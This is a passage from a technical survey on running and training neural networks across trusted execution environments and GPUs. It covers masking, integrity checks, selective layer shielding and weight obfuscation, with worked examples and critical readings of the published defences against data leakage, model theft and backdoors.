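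Adding secrecy to VeriAttn would be difficult. It reduces traffic by letting the GPU run several operations in a row, including the exponentials, and return only what the TEE needs to check. Chen and colleagues note that existing masks protect a single matrix product, so the TEE would need a new way to recover the true result after the whole sequence. They leave this to future work.

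## Training with outsourced gradients

The designs described so far run a finished model with fixed weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers. The program then works backwards through the layers to compute gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss.

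For one linear layer, let *X* hold the batch's inputs, with one row per example, and let *G* hold the gradients for the layer's outputs. A training step needs three matrix products:

| Purpose | Product | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | *XW* | Inputs and weights |
| Gradient for the inputs, which the previous layer needs | *GW*ᵀ | Output gradients and weights |
| Gradient for the weights | *X*ᵀ*G* | Inputs and output gradients |

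Each of the three products takes the same number of multiplications, so a training step takes about three times as much work as inference on the same batch. *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) reports that a GTX 1080 Ti GPU performed VGG16's linear operations 127 times as fast as an SGX enclave in the forward pass and 149 times as fast in the backward pass.

### Why Slalom cannot train a network

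Slalom's corrections depend on the weights, which change after every batch. Preparing new corrections would take the enclave as much work as computing the layer itself.

The stored vectors for Freivalds' check also become invalid, but replacing them adds little computation relative to the work for a large batch. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a batch of 128 examples, a complete check with a new random vector takes about 17.8 million multiplications, compared with 2.1 billion for the product. Checking therefore still saves work during training, but masking needs a different method.

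The weight gradient is hard to outsource for the same reason as attention. Both *X* and *G* depend on the training data, so masking both leaves cross terms that the enclave cannot compute in advance.

Rounding is also harder in training. Slalom's fixed scale rounds anything smaller than 1/512 to zero, and gradients are often that small. Their typical size changes as training proceeds. Ng, Chow and colleagues point out in *Goten* that a developer can choose a suitable scale for a finished model by looking at its values, but can't know those values before training.

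### DarKnight mixes several inputs

DarKnight avoids corrections by having the GPUs also compute the mask's product with the weights. The enclave mixes *K* inputs and a mask, which is a random noise vector *r*, into *K* + 1 encodings. Each encoding is a linear combination of all the inputs and the mask, with secret random coefficients. The enclave sends each encoding to a different GPU, which multiplies it by the weights. The results give the enclave *K* + 1 equations in *K* + 1 unknowns, which are the *K* true outputs and the mask's product with the weights. It solves them and keeps only the outputs.

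Take *K* = 2 and the layer from the earlier examples, whose weights have the rows (1, −2) and (2, 1), with arithmetic modulo 11. The inputs are *x*₁ = (2, 1) and *x*₂ = (1, 3), and the noise is *r* = (5, 9). To keep the example simple, all coefficients are 0 or 1:

| GPU | Encoding | Numbers sent | Result returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₁ + *r* | (7, 10) | (5, 7) |
| 2 | *x*₂ + *r* | (6, 1) | (8, 0) |
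| 3 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *r* | (8, 2) | (1, 8) |

GPU 3's encoding minus GPU 2's is *x*₁, so GPU 3's result minus GPU 2's is the output for *x*₁, which is (1, 8) − (8, 0) = (−7, 8), or (4, −3) modulo 11. GPU 3's result minus GPU 1's is the output for *x*₂, which is (−4, 1), or (7, 1) modulo 11.

The enclave's work does not depend on the size of the weight matrix. With *K* = 2 and random coefficients, mixing takes nine multiplications per input position, and recovering the outputs takes six per output position. The GPUs compute three products instead of two. In general, protection increases their work by a fraction 1/*K*.

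#### Recovering the weight gradient

The weight gradient for the group is *x*₁ᵀ*g*₁ + *x*₂ᵀ*g*₂, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the output gradients of the two examples. Training uses the average, which is half this sum. DarKnight exploits the fact that the enclave needs only the sum, not the separate terms.

The GPUs keep their encodings from the forward pass. GPU 1 multiplies its encoding by *g*₂, GPU 2 multiplies its encoding by *g*₁, and GPU 3 multiplies its encoding by *g*₁ + *g*₂. The enclave subtracts the results of GPUs 1 and 2 from that of GPU 3:

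(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *r*)ᵀ(*g*₁ + *g*₂) − (*x*₁ + *r*)ᵀ*g*₂ − (*x*₂ + *r*)ᵀ*g*₁ = *x*₁ᵀ*g*₁ + *x*₂ᵀ*g*₂

All the terms with noise cancel, and so do the products of one example's input with the other's gradient. If *g*₁ = (1, −1) and *g*₂ = (0, 1), the GPUs return these matrices:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | (0, 7) | (0, 10) |
| GPU 2 | (6, −6) | (1, −1) |
| GPU 3 | (8, 0) | (2, 0) |
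| GPU 3 − GPU 1 − GPU 2 | (2, −1) | (1, −9), or (1, 2) |

The last line is the correct gradient for the group.

With random coefficients, the enclave must choose its numbers to produce the same cancellation. Let the matrix *A* hold the coefficients of the encodings, with one column per encoding. Let *B* hold the numbers by which the GPUs multiply the gradients, and let the diagonal matrix Γ hold the factors by which the enclave multiplies the GPUs' results before adding them. These matrices must satisfy *B*ᵀΓ*A*ᵀ = (*I* 0), where *I* is the identity matrix and the final column of zeros removes the noise. The GPUs receive *B*, while *A* and Γ stay in the enclave.

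#### GPUs that must not cooperate

Every encoding contains a nonzero multiple of the noise. The noise is uniformly random in a finite field, so one encoding on its own is a one-time pad encryption.

However, two encodings share the same noise. In the example, anyone who has the encodings of GPUs 2 and 3 can subtract one from the other and obtain *x*₁. If the coefficients are random and secret, the GPUs' owners must first find the right multiples to subtract, but the one-time pad no longer protects the data. To withstand *M* cooperating GPUs, the enclave must add *M* independent noise vectors and use *K* + *M* GPUs. For example, protecting groups of four inputs against two cooperating GPUs requires six GPUs.

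Hashemi and colleagues assume that attackers have broken into some of a cloud provider's machines, which is a different threat from the one Slalom addresses. They suggest renting GPUs in several regions or from several providers. If all the GPUs are in one server, its owner controls all of them, and DarKnight's guarantee does not apply. An earlier version by Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2020), also called *DarKnight*, sent all the encodings to a single GPU.

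#### Unmasked gradients

The privacy proof covers only the encodings, but the GPUs also receive every example's output gradients unmasked. These gradients depend on the examples and their labels, although Hashemi and colleagues argue that computing them involves no sensitive inputs.

In a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer's outputs is the predicted probability of each class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. Only the correct class has a negative value, so the GPU's owner can read off the label of every training image. In the earlier layers of a network such as VGG16, a nonzero gradient at the input of a ReLU shows that this input was positive. An attacker who has the weights could use thousands of such facts to narrow down what the image looked like.

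The GPUs also receive the combined weight gradient to update the model, and other researchers have reconstructed training data from such updates. DarKnight makes this harder by adding up the gradients of many small groups of images, for example 128 images in total, before releasing the sum. Until then, the enclave encrypts each group's gradient and keeps it in ordinary memory.

#### Checking with one more encoding

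The enclave detects wrong results by sending an extra encoding to another GPU. The enclave then has more equations than unknowns, and the equations agree only if the results are consistent.

Suppose that GPU 4 receives 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *r*, which is (0, 6). This equals three times the encoding sent to GPU 3, minus the encodings sent to GPUs 1 and 2, so the results must satisfy the same relation. The first three GPUs' results give 3(1, 8) − (5, 7) − (8, 0) = (1, 6) modulo 11, which matches what GPU 4 returns. If GPU 1 had returned (6, 7) instead of (5, 7), the calculation would have given (0, 6), and the enclave would have noticed the mismatch with GPU 4's result.

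One GPU cannot falsify results undetected this way. Two cooperating GPUs could choose errors that cancel, but only if they knew or guessed the ratio of their secret coefficients. DarKnight uses the prime 2²⁵ − 39, so a random guess succeeds about once in 33.6 million attempts.

#### Speed and accuracy

Hashemi and colleagues used an Intel Xeon E-2174G with SGX and GTX 1080 Ti GPUs, and emulated a network connection of 40 gigabits a second between the enclave and each GPU. They timed training on ImageNet with groups of two images and three GPUs. In a simple version, the enclave and the GPUs took turns. In a faster version, the enclave prepared the next group while the GPUs worked:

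| Model | Speed-up over the enclave alone, taking turns | Speed-up with overlapping work | Speed-up of three unprotected GPUs over DarKnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Over 8 | 11.4 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 41 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 28 |

As in inference, the enclave's own work limits the speed. When the enclave and the GPUs ran one after the other, the GPUs' calculations took only 4 to 6% of the time. Non-linear operations took half the time in VGG16 and three quarters in ResNet-50. In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the enclave has to compute batch normalization, which rescales activations using their average and spread over the batch.

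DarKnight's accuracy tests used a much easier task than its speed tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, training with DarKnight for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. DarKnight uses Slalom's scale of 256, but in VGG networks it also divides a vector by its largest entry when the values go out of range.

In *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware*, Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021) describe a version that uses floating-point numbers and Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 20,000, while activations were at most 1. They bound the mutual information between an activation and an encoding (how much one reveals about the other) at 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is less than the rounding error of single precision but not zero, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than a one-time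 pad's.

DarKnight can also run trained models, with no offline phase. With groups of four images, VGG16 ran 15 times as fast as in the enclave alone and 30% faster than with Slalom's masks on the same hardware. Unlike with Slalom, the enclave did not have to load and decrypt corrections. But a group of four needs five GPUs that do not collude, while Slalom needs one.

### Goten hides the weights too

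Ng and colleagues designed Goten for organisations that want to keep both the model and the data secret from the GPUs. Every product in training, including those in the forward pass, then has two secret factors.

Goten uses three servers that must not cooperate. Two of them have an enclave, and both enclaves hold the same data and weights. To multiply *a* by *b*, they draw the same masks *u* and *v* and send their GPUs *e* = *a* − *u* and *f* = *b* − *v*. They also split *a* into two random-looking shares that add up to *a*, split *b* in the same way, and give each GPU one share of each. The third server computes *uv*, which contains only masks. The true product is

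*ab* = *af* + *eb* − *ef* + *uv*

Both GPUs have *e* and *f*, so each can multiply them by its shares of *a* and *b*. The enclaves add the GPUs' results and *uv*. The values on one server's GPU reveal nothing about the data or the weights, but any two of the three servers could together recover both. Goten assumes the GPUs return correct results.

Goten adopts a rounding method that chooses a new scale in every step. The enclave finds the largest value in a matrix, scales the matrix by a power of two so that the values fit into eight bits, and rounds each value up or down at random so that the errors tend to cancel. The enclave keeps the weights in floating-point format, so small updates are not lost.

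Ng and colleagues used Goten to train VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, on CIFAR-10. Goten processed about 197,000 images an hour, 6.84 times as many as a version that ran entirely in an enclave. It reached 89% accuracy within 40 hours but, unlike the enclave-only version, did not reach 90% in 200 epochs.

Goten did not test the complete system with SGX's protection switched on. The cloud machines it used had suitable GPUs but could only simulate SGX, so it measured the enclave's work on a desktop computer and combined the timings. It estimates that the connection between the servers must carry at least 100 megabits a second for the system to be faster than the enclave alone.

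### AsymML keeps the most informative part

DarKnight and Goten both rely on certain parties not colluding. *3LegRace* (Niu, Ali and Avestimehr, 2021) presents AsymML, a system that avoids this assumption and works with a single GPU, but provides a weaker kind of privacy.

AsymML relies on the similarity between channels in image networks. The enclave approximates a layer's input by combinations of a few principal channels, which it finds with a fast version of singular value decomposition. This low-rank part contains most of the image's information. The enclave convolves it with the weights, which takes little time because there are few channels. In one of the paper's cost estimates, the enclave handles one principal channel for every 16 original ones. The GPU receives the rest of the input, with some Gaussian noise added, and convolves it with the weights. The enclave then adds the two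 results.

The enclave does not remove the noise afterwards, so the noise must be small enough for training to succeed. Splitting the input first makes this possible. Niu and colleagues report that the remainder is no more than 5% of the size of the original, so it needs only a twentieth of the noise for the same level of differential privacy. On ImageNet, AsymML was almost as accurate as normal training. Adding noise to the whole input for the same privacy guarantee reduced accuracy considerably.

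The guarantee limits what the GPU can learn about whether one image was in the training data. Niu and colleagues set its main parameter, ε, to 1, so including an image can make any observation at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small probability of failure. But their formula for the noise does not depend on the number of layers or epochs. The GPU receives a new noisy remainder of each image in every layer and every epoch, and the privacy loss adds up, as in SpliTEE, so the protection over a whole training run is weaker than ε = 1 suggests. The GPU also receives the output gradients, as in DarKnight.

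Niu and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10. The first trained a generator to reconstruct images from the noisy remainders. The target model classified about 11% of the reconstructions correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The second searched for images that would produce the observed gradients. It matched the gradients closely but failed to recover the original images. They ran this attack on batches of 64 images, although such attacks are known to work best on single images.

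AsymML trained VGG networks up to 7.6 times as fast as the enclave alone, and ResNets 5.8 times as fast. It was about 15 times slower than an unprotected GPU. In the backward pass, moving data between the enclave and the GPU often took longer than the enclave's calculations.

Using more enclaves can bring similar gains without a GPU. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) divided training among 32 SGX enclaves and processed data 4.7 to 19.6 times as fast as with one. Each enclave adds a mask to its weight gradient. The masks sum to zero, so another enclave that combines the masked gradients can recover only the sum of the original gradients.

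### GOAT checks random steps

Sometimes the training data is public but the trained model must be trustworthy. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) gives the example of a model that recognises traffic signs. An attacker who controls the GPU could insert a backdoor that makes the model misclassify any sign with a certain pattern but otherwise work normally. Testing the finished model on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor.

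GOAT gives the GPU the real data. The enclave chooses the examples for each batch and supplies any other random numbers the training needs, so the correct result of each step is fixed. The GPU returns the gradients, and the enclave updates the weights. For randomly chosen steps, the enclave also saves the intermediate results and checks them later, while the GPU continues training. If the enclave finds no errors, it signs a certificate that links the final weights to the training data.

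Suppose the enclave checks each step with probability *v*, and the attacker alters *n* steps without knowing which ones the enclave will check. Each altered step escapes with probability 1 − *v*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ

If the enclave checks 10% of training steps, it detects an attack on a single step only 10% of the time, but it detects an attack on 66 steps more than 99.9% of the time. If it checks 1% of steps, an attacker would have to alter 688 steps to be caught with the same probability.

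The probability of detection depends on the number of altered steps, not their share of the total. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues say that a 10% verification rate detects an attacker who alters five steps in 100,000 with a probability above 99.9%. By the formula, this holds only if training takes about 1.3 million steps or more, so that the attacker alters at least 66. In a run of 100,000 steps with five altered, the probability of detection would be 41%.

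GOAT therefore limits how much damage one step can do. The enclave clips the gradients, replacing any value outside a narrow range with the nearest limit. With a limit of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, simple gradient descent can move a weight by at most 0.00005 in a step, so moving it by 0.01 takes at least 200 steps. Clipping at this level barely affected the accuracy of honestly trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 when the learning rate was suitable.

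To find out how many steps an attack takes, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues inserted backdoors into models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They varied the backdoor pattern, the attack's starting time and the share of altered images in each batch, and analysed 267 successful attacks. They concluded from these that GOAT can be 2 to 20 times as fast as training in the enclave while detecting attacks with a probability of 99.9%.

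Part of the gain comes from Freivalds' check, which made verifying a step about 2.2 times as fast as recomputing it for VGG networks and 1.2 times for ResNets. The rest comes from leaving most steps unverified, and this part was calculated rather than measured in complete training runs. The detection rate also depends on the attacks tested. A more efficient attack would need fewer steps, so the enclave would have to check more often.

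### Obstacles to training transformers

All four systems trained image classifiers, the largest of which had about 140 million weights. None trained a transformer, and their methods would not carry over easily to one.

DarKnight can recover each output in the forward pass because all inputs share the same weights. Attention multiplies each text's queries by that text's own keys, and the model uses each product separately, so recovering only their sum would not help. With DarKnight, the enclave would therefore have to compute attention itself in both the forward and backward passes. Goten's method works for any product of two secrets, so it could compute the attention scores on the GPU, but the enclave would still have to compute the softmax.

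Traffic would also grow with the model, because in DarKnight every GPU returns a weight gradient as large as the model for each group of inputs. For a model with 7 billion weights, at four bytes per number, that is 28 GB per GPU. A group of four texts needs five GPUs, which would return 140 GB. At the 15 GB a second that Chen and colleagues measured between a TDX machine and its GPU, the transfer alone would take more than nine seconds. The TEE could reduce the traffic per text by treating a stack of many texts as one input, but it would need enough memory to hold all their activations.

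## Keeping only selected layers in the enclave

The simplest way to split a network is by layer. The TEE runs some layers, and the GPU runs the rest on unmasked weights and activations. This spares the TEE from masking data and lets the GPU run many layers in a row, including the non-linear functions, without stopping to exchange data with the TEE.

Which layers belong in the TEE depends on what must be kept secret. The TEE runs the first layers to hide a client's input, because their activations still resemble the input. It often runs the last layers, which are the most specialised, to hide a model or its training data. In both cases, researchers usually test the split by attacking the exposed part, and consider it safe if the attack fails.

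### Origami: masks first, open computation later

Narra, Lin and colleagues tested Slalom's masks in their work on Origami, a system for hiding a client's images. Origami masks the early layers as Slalom does, up to the point where an attacker can no longer reconstruct the image from the activations. It then runs all the remaining layers on the GPU without masks.

To find the switching point, Narra and colleagues attack each layer in turn with a pair of neural networks. The generator receives the layer's activations and is trained to reconstruct the original image. The discriminator receives the same activations with either a real image or a generated one, and is trained to tell which it is. Training the two against each other improves the generator. The attacker may send the service unlimited images of its own to collect training examples. Narra and colleagues then score the reconstructions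 by their structural similarity to the originals, where 0 means no similarity.

In VGG16, the attack recovered images from the first two layers but failed at the third, a pooling layer that shrinks the picture. It succeeded again at the fourth. The procedure therefore accepts a layer only if the attack also fails at the next two. This led to the sixth layer, so Origami masks four convolutions and leaves the other nine and the three fully connected layers unmasked. The similarity between recovered and original images stayed below 0.2 for all layers after the seventh.

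The result at the third layer also exposes a weakness of the test, because the generator failed to reconstruct the image from an output that contained enough information to do so. The fourth layer computes its output from the third layer's output alone, so it cannot add information about the image. An attacker with the third layer's output could run the fourth layer and reconstruct the image from the result. Checking two more layers catches this particular failure, but a stronger attack might succeed even where this one failed at every later layer.

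Attacks have improved since 2019. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes how early methods searched for any image that would produce the observed activations, while later ones used a pre-trained network to keep the search among realistic images. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) guides the search with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and reconstructs detailed images from deep layers of large vision models. This result makes depth alone a doubtful defence, though it does not show that Origami is broken, because *DRAG* attacked different networks.

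Even a perfect reconstruction test would cover only the client's input, and the client also wants to hide the network's output. Origami runs its last layers unprotected on the GPU, so the server's owner can read that output. For example, the owner might learn the diagnosis from a hospital's scan without being able to reconstruct the scan itself.

In return for this weaker privacy, Origami is modestly faster than Slalom. VGG16 ran 12.7 times as fast as in the enclave alone and VGG19 15.1 times, compared with 10 and 11 times for Slalom. The gain is small because Origami still masks four early convolutions, where activations are largest. These produce about 71% of the numbers that Slalom would have to unmask in VGG16. Origami was still about eight times slower than an unprotected GPU. Running the first six layers inside the enclave without masks gave a speed-up of only about four times.

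### DarkneTZ hides the last layer

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi et al., 2020) aims to protect a different secret, namely whether a particular record was in the model's training data. A vendor's model runs on a customer's phone, and the vendor wants to prevent attacks that work this out, known as membership inference. For a medical model, such an attack could reveal that someone was a patient.

The last layers contain the most information of this kind, because the first layers learn general features, such as colours, that differ little between datasets. DarkneTZ therefore puts the last layers in TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and small devices. On the phone-like board that Mo and colleagues used, TrustZone had only 16 MB of memory.

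Hiding only the last layer defeated the attack. The target model was AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Hiding its last layer reduced the attack's precision from 84.7% to 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference. The protection added about 3% to the processor time for inference.

### An attacker with the public base model

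Developers rarely train a model from nothing. They usually download a public one and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on their own data. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, pointed out that an attacker can download the same public model, and tested what this does to selective shielding. Their attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Take a public model with the same structure as the private one.
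2. Replace its weights with the private model's weights wherever the GPU exposes them.
3. Send the private model some images, note the labels it returns, and train the copy on them to fill in the hidden part.

The attacker may send only a number of images below 1% of the size of the training set, which means under 500 for CIFAR-10. It receives only labels, without the model's confidence in them.

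Zhang and colleagues chose one design for each of five kinds of split. They tested three networks on four datasets, which gives 12 cases. The table shows how accurate the stolen copy of ResNet-18 was on CIFAR-10, the average over all cases as a multiple of the result against a fully shielded model, and the average accuracy of membership inference using the copy:

| Kept in the TEE | Design | Stolen ResNet-18 | Average multiple | Membership inference |
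|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 95.9% | 4.28 | 70% |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.6% | 3.92 | 64% |
| First four layers | Serdab | 93.9% | 4.03 | 67% |
| Largest 1% of weights, and ReLU | Magnitude | 89.9% | 3.91 | 62% |
| Random 20% of layers | Soter | 92.6% | 3.76 | 58% |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 91.6% | 4.28 | 70% |
| Everything | Full shielding | 19.9% | 1.00 | 50% |

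Every design left the model almost as easy to steal as if it had no protection. DarkneTZ, for example, hides a layer that is only a small part of the network. The attacker has all the real layers before it, so a few hundred labels are enough to train a replacement. The completed copy then gives the attacker the confidence scores that DarkneTZ had hidden. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, membership inference against DarkneTZ reached 81%.

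Putting more layers in the TEE makes theft harder, but matching the protection of full shielding leaves little computation for the GPU. The TEE had to do 82 to 95% of the computation on average, depending on the kind of split. Zhang and colleagues found no rule for predicting the right amount. When they hid AlexNet's last layers, 39% of the computation was enough for one dataset, but CIFAR-10 required all of it.

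They attribute the problem to developers fine-tuning the model before deciding which parts to hide. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so by then private information is already everywhere in it.

### TEESlice separates the private part before training

Their remedy, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer freezes the public model as the backbone and adds small modules called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a nearby later layer. A slice is about one-eighteenth the size of the layer it feeds. The developer trains only the slices on the private data, so the backbone's weights remain the ones anyone can download.

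The first version has too many slices for a TEE. During training, each slice's output is multiplied by a number that measures the slice's importance. The developer repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's.

On the customer's device, the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear functions, and the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers. TEESlice uses Slalom's masks and Freivalds' check for the data that passes between the two. The customer already knows the input, so the masks protect the model. An attacker who saw a slice's inputs and outputs could collect enough examples to work out its weights. The masks must be fresh each time. Saini and colleagues describe an attack on another partly shielded model that recovers all its weights because the model reuses its noise.

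Against the same attacker, copies stolen from TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies stolen from a fully shielded model, and membership inference did no better than guessing. The stolen ResNet-18 reached 31.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.9% under full shielding. The attacker's choice of starting model probably explains this gap, because starting from the original model's structure instead of TEESlice's gave 17.3%. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 and found no significant difference from full shielding.

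The TEE did 4.95% of the computation on average. Apart from AlexNet, which improved, the models lost 0.34% of their accuracy on average, although ResNet-18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100. An earlier design, eNNclave, also used a public backbone but put only the last layer in the TEE, and its accuracy fell by 34% on average. Placing slices throughout the network appears to explain the smaller loss.

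On a desktop computer with SGX and a GTX 1080 GPU, TEESlice was on average 18 times as fast as the enclave alone. This average is inflated because Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the backbone in every test, so the gain of 27 to 47 times for VGG16 comes partly from replacing VGG16 with a smaller network. For ResNet-18 itself, TEESlice processed 47 to 65 images a second, compared with 7.7 in the enclave and 289 on the unprotected GPU. The slices took 40% of the running time, moving data took 36%, the non-linear functions took 21%, and the GPU took under 3%.

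### Small private modules in language models

Language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method, already have a counterpart to slices. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8 have 65,536 weights together, while the original has 16.8 million. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, keeps these additions in the TEE and removes the ones with the smallest weights.

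Masks still cannot protect attention efficiently, so Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention modules with a variant that uses fixed weights. Replacing all of them would considerably harm the model, so they use training to determine which ones to replace.

The approach also needs a public model to build on. A company that trained its own language model from scratch has no public part to leave on the GPU.

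In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) choose which parts of a language model to put in the enclave by how useful they would be to a thief. They keep the attention projections, the feed-forward layers and any LoRA additions in an SGX enclave. Their prototype, a version of LLaMA-2 with only four layers, generated 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 1.81 in the enclave alone and 17.40 on the GPU alone.

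The source of this gain is unclear because the paper describes the split inconsistently. According to its abstract, the non-linear layers are in the enclave, but according to its list of components, the activation functions are on the GPU and most of the large matrices are in the enclave. The second arrangement would leave the GPU little heavy work. It would also be risky, because an activation function cannot run on masked numbers, so the GPU would receive the real outputs of a hidden layer, which could help an attacker work out that layer's weights.

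Nayan and colleagues tested SecureInfer's security by training a copy on the model's answers, and 56% of the copy's tokens matched the original's, compared with 83% in one test without defences. The improvement must come from SecureInfer's slight randomisation of its answers, because where the layers run makes no difference to an attacker who sees only answers. The test did not include an attacker who reads the GPU's memory, so it does not settle whether keeping only selected layers in the enclave is secure.

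### Choosing what to hide by simulated attack

TEESlice requires the developer to train the model in a particular way. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a trained model and looks for the tensors, or individual blocks of weights, that a thief would need most.

One method ranks each tensor by the product of two factors. The first is how much changes to the tensor reduced the model's errors during training, averaged over its weights. The second is how much the tensor differs from its counterpart in the public model in directing attention to parts of an image. If the two tensors behave alike, hiding the private one achieves little because the attacker can use the public one instead.

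Sun and colleagues then simulate a theft and hide more tensors, in order of rank, until the stolen copy is at most one percentage point more accurate than one stolen under full shielding. To save time, they judge each copy by how quickly it learns in at most 20 rounds of training instead of completing 100. They use a similar procedure to choose which activations to mask against membership inference. Finally, TensorShield runs each critical tensor either in the TEE or in disguised form on the GPU, whichever is faster.

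For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights met the target, but hiding the last four layers, which hold over 85% of the weights, did not.

On a phone-like board, TensorShield ran four image classifiers on average 5.85 times as fast as GroupCover, and up to 25.35 times as fast. GroupCover disguises all the linear layers and runs them on the GPU, which can be slower than not using the GPU at all. ResNet-18 took 0.93 seconds to process one CIFAR-100 image with GroupCover, 0.30 seconds entirely in the TEE and 0.12 seconds with TensorShield. TensorShield was also on average 4.32 times as fast as Occlumency, which runs everything in the TEE, and up to 16.89 times as fast. On a Raspberry Pi, where TensorShield did not use a GPU, it was on average 2.11 times as fast as Occlumency.

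The stolen copies were on average 1.03 times as accurate as those stolen under full shielding, and membership inference was no more accurate than under full shielding. These results are limited evidence of protection, because Sun and colleagues used the same theft method, Knockoff Nets, to choose the tensors and to test the protection. The selection continues until this method stops working, so it was expected to fail in the final test. In the ResNet-18 example, about 92% of the fine-tuned weights remain outside the enclave, and an attacker may find a better way to use them.

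Experiments of this kind can show that a split leaks at least a certain amount, but they cannot rule out a better attack that extracts more. TEESlice has a stronger argument, which does not depend on the attacker's skill, because the GPU holds only public weights and masked data. If the masks are sound and the TEE is secure, the attacker has only the model's answers to work with, as under full shielding.

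A measured defence can still be worthwhile if it makes stealing the model cost more than the model is worth. But the vendor cannot later strengthen the defence for weights that are already exposed, because a customer can copy them now and wait for a better attack. A server's owner can likewise store the exposed activations from a patient's scan.

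## Disguising the weights before the GPU sees them

A vendor who has fine-tuned every layer of a model may not want any of them to be readable on a customer's GPU. With weight obfuscation, the vendor can still use the GPU. The TEE transforms each weight matrix with a secret key and gives the GPU only the result. The GPU multiplies by these disguised weights, and the TEE uses the key to recover the true output.

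The obvious disguise is to add a secret random matrix *R* of the same size to the weights *W*. The GPU returns *X*(*W* + *R*) = *XW* + *XR*, and the TEE subtracts *XR*. In a finite field this would be a one-time pad for the weights. But computing *XR* takes as many multiplications as *XW*, so the TEE could just compute *XW* itself. It also can't prepare *XR* in advance, as it does with Slalom's corrections, because *X* depends on the user's input.

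A useful disguise therefore needs some structure that lets it be removed with little computation. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that most of the efficient schemes rely on four kinds of structure.

### Four cheap disguises

The layer from the earlier examples has weights with the rows (1, −2) and (2, 1), and turns the input (2, 1) into (4, −3). In ordinary arithmetic, the four disguises work on it as follows:

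| Disguise | Formula | Rows the GPU receives | GPU's answer | How the TEE recovers (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | *W*Π | (−2, 1) and (1, 2) | (−3, 4) | Swaps the two numbers |
| Column scaling | *WD* | (3, −4) and (6, 2) | (12, −6) | Divides by 3 and 2 |
| Sparse mask | *W* + *S* | (6, −2) and (2, 1) | (14, −3) | Subtracts 2 × 5 from the first number |
| Low-rank mask | *W* + *AB*ᵀ | (3, −3) and (8, −2) | (14, −8) | Subtracts 5 × (2, −1) |

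The matrix Π reorders the columns, and *D* multiplies each column by its own secret number. *S* is zero almost everywhere, and in the example it adds 5 to a single weight. The low-rank mask changes every weight but, like a LoRA addition, is the product of two thin matrices. Here *A* is the column (1, 3) and *B*ᵀ is the row (2, −1). The TEE multiplies the input by *A*, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and then multiplies 5 by the row.

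For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, computing *XW* takes 16.8 million multiplications per token. Undoing a permutation takes no arithmetic, and undoing a scaling takes 4,096 divisions. Undoing a sparse mask takes one multiplication for each altered weight, or about 168,000 if the mask alters 1% of them. Undoing a low-rank mask takes 8,192*r* multiplications, where *r* is the mask's rank, the number of columns in *A*.

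These savings are smaller in practice. Zhou and colleagues timed a layer with 768 inputs and outputs on 768 tokens. The GPU computed the product in about 0.25 milliseconds, but the TEE then took 0.9 milliseconds to undo a scaling, 4.1 to undo a permutation, 7.4 to remove a sparse mask and 3.1 to remove a rank-one mask.

### The published schemes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, compared nine earlier and new schemes in this way. Together with the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, their work places the best-known ones as follows:

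| Scheme | Disguise | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Soter (2022) | Scaling | One secret number for a whole layer, changed periodically |
| ShadowNet (2023) | Permutation, scaling and a dense mask | The GPU also computes the mask's effect |
| NNSplitter (2023) | Sparse mask | Alters about 0.002% of the weights |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | Permutation | A different order for each layer |
| TSQP (2025) | Scaling | Training also pushes the weights away from the public model's |
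| LoRO (2025) | Low-rank mask | Alters every weight |
| ArrowCloak (2025) | Permutation, scaling and a mask of rank one | Designed to resist the attack in *Game of Arrows* |

Removing ShadowNet's dense mask would take too much computation for the TEE, so the GPU does that too. Zhou and colleagues point out that this exposes some information about the mask to the GPU.

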